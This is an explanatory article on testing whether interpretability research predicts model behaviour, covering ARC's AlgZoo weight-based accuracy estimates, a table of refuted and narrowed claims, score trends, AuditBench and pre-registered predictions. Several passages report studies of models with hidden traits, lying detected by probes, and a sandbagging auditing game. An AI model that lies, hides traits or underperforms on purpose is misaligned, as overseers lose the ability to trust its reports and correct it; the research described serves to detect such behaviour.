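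### Predicting behaviour from the weights alone

All these methods involve running the model. The hardest kind of prediction is to work out a network's accuracy from its weights alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of tiny networks for this purpose. Each has between 8 and 1,408 weights and was trained on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

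The baseline is to run the network on random lists and count its mistakes. If the true accuracy is $p$, the typical error of this estimate after $n$ lists is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Testing a network with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 lists gives an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Running such a small network takes almost no compute, so an estimate from its weights can compete only if it is accurate and also needs very little compute.

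ARC's researchers easily beat random sampling at estimating the error rate of a network with 10 weights. They calculated from the weights that it would make a mistake on about one list in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. Establishing this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of random lists. On a network with 32 weights, which they think they more or less understand, they roughly matched sampling.

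They failed with a network that has 432 weights. They did find some of the mechanism. If $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ are the numbers in the list, one neuron keeps track of the largest positive number up to the one before last:

$$\max(0, x_0, \ldots, x_{t-2})$$

Other neurons keep a similar maximum that leaves out one number. The researchers learned enough from this to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy. But they couldn't turn what they knew into a competitive estimate of the original network's accuracy, because most of the remaining neurons had many strong connections to one another and the researchers had no good way to deal with the errors in their approximations. They say that producing such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough, and have set it as a public challenge.

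ARC could fail this test and still have learned something about the network, and an explanation can be useful for other questions without beating sampling. But sampling is poor at finding rare failures, since it takes about ten million runs to see something that happens once in ten million. An estimate from the weights could in principle reveal it much sooner, and unlike a compact proof, the estimate wouldn't have to be guaranteed correct.

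### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps help people predict an image classifier | Some helped with huskies and leaves, but none with foxes | Narrowed |
| A high simulation score shows that a neuron's description is accurate | Top-scoring descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active | Refuted |
| Knowing a mechanism helps to predict mistakes on unfamiliar inputs | Best in eight of ten settings, but one team tested it, mainly on one model | None yet |
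| A probe trained on instructed lies detects lying in general | AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and to chance for one kind of lie | Refuted |
| Tools that read internals help an auditor find hidden traits | They helped with some models and made matters worse with others | Narrowed |

### Have scores risen over the years?

If interpretability researchers are accumulating knowledge, explanations from 2026 should predict a model's behaviour better than those from 2016 did. The most direct check would be to score new methods as they appear, using the same test and baseline each time. The studies with people don't form such a series, because Hase and Bansal used different models, tasks and scores from Colin and colleagues. But Colin and colleagues tested older and newer methods on the same tasks. Plain gradients, from 2013, did best on leaves, and Grad-CAM, from 2017, did best on huskies, so the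 newer method was not consistently better.

Simulation scores have risen partly because language models have improved. OpenAI found that descriptions scored higher when a more capable model wrote them, so scores would have risen even if nobody had learned anything new about neurons. Descriptions have also become cheaper to produce. EleutherAI estimated that it could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The lower cost lets researchers test more descriptions but doesn't make them more accurate.

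AuditBench could become the fixed test the field needs, since its models, agent and scoring are public. The first scores date from February 2026, so there is no trend yet. Anyone who adds scores from a newer agent will also need to rerun the condition where the agent only chats, or gains from the better agent could be mistaken for progress in interpretability.

### Predictions made in advance

Researchers rarely write down what they expect before they see the results, but there are exceptions. He et al. registered in advance how many experiments their claims about circuits would need. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team stated its confidence about each of five models before it learned the answers. The team classified only one correctly at first and two after further tests. Without such a record, researchers could easily remember the suspicions that turned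 out to be right and forget the others.

In an auditing game, the auditors must say what hidden trait they think a model has before anyone reveals it. Someone with a new explanation of a circuit could also commit to predictions in advance by publishing ten untested prompts with a predicted output for each and, for comparison, the guesses of a person who has only chatted with the model.

People have also made predictions about the field as a whole. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet that if interpretability stayed on its 2025 course, it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that Anthropic had "a goal" of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but this was a target rather than a forecast.

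Neither date has arrived as of early December 2026, though "by 2027" could mean the start of that year. Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", so people could argue about the result after the deadline. To settle it, Anthropic would have to say which problems count, what share of them its tools must find, and how many false alarms it would accept.
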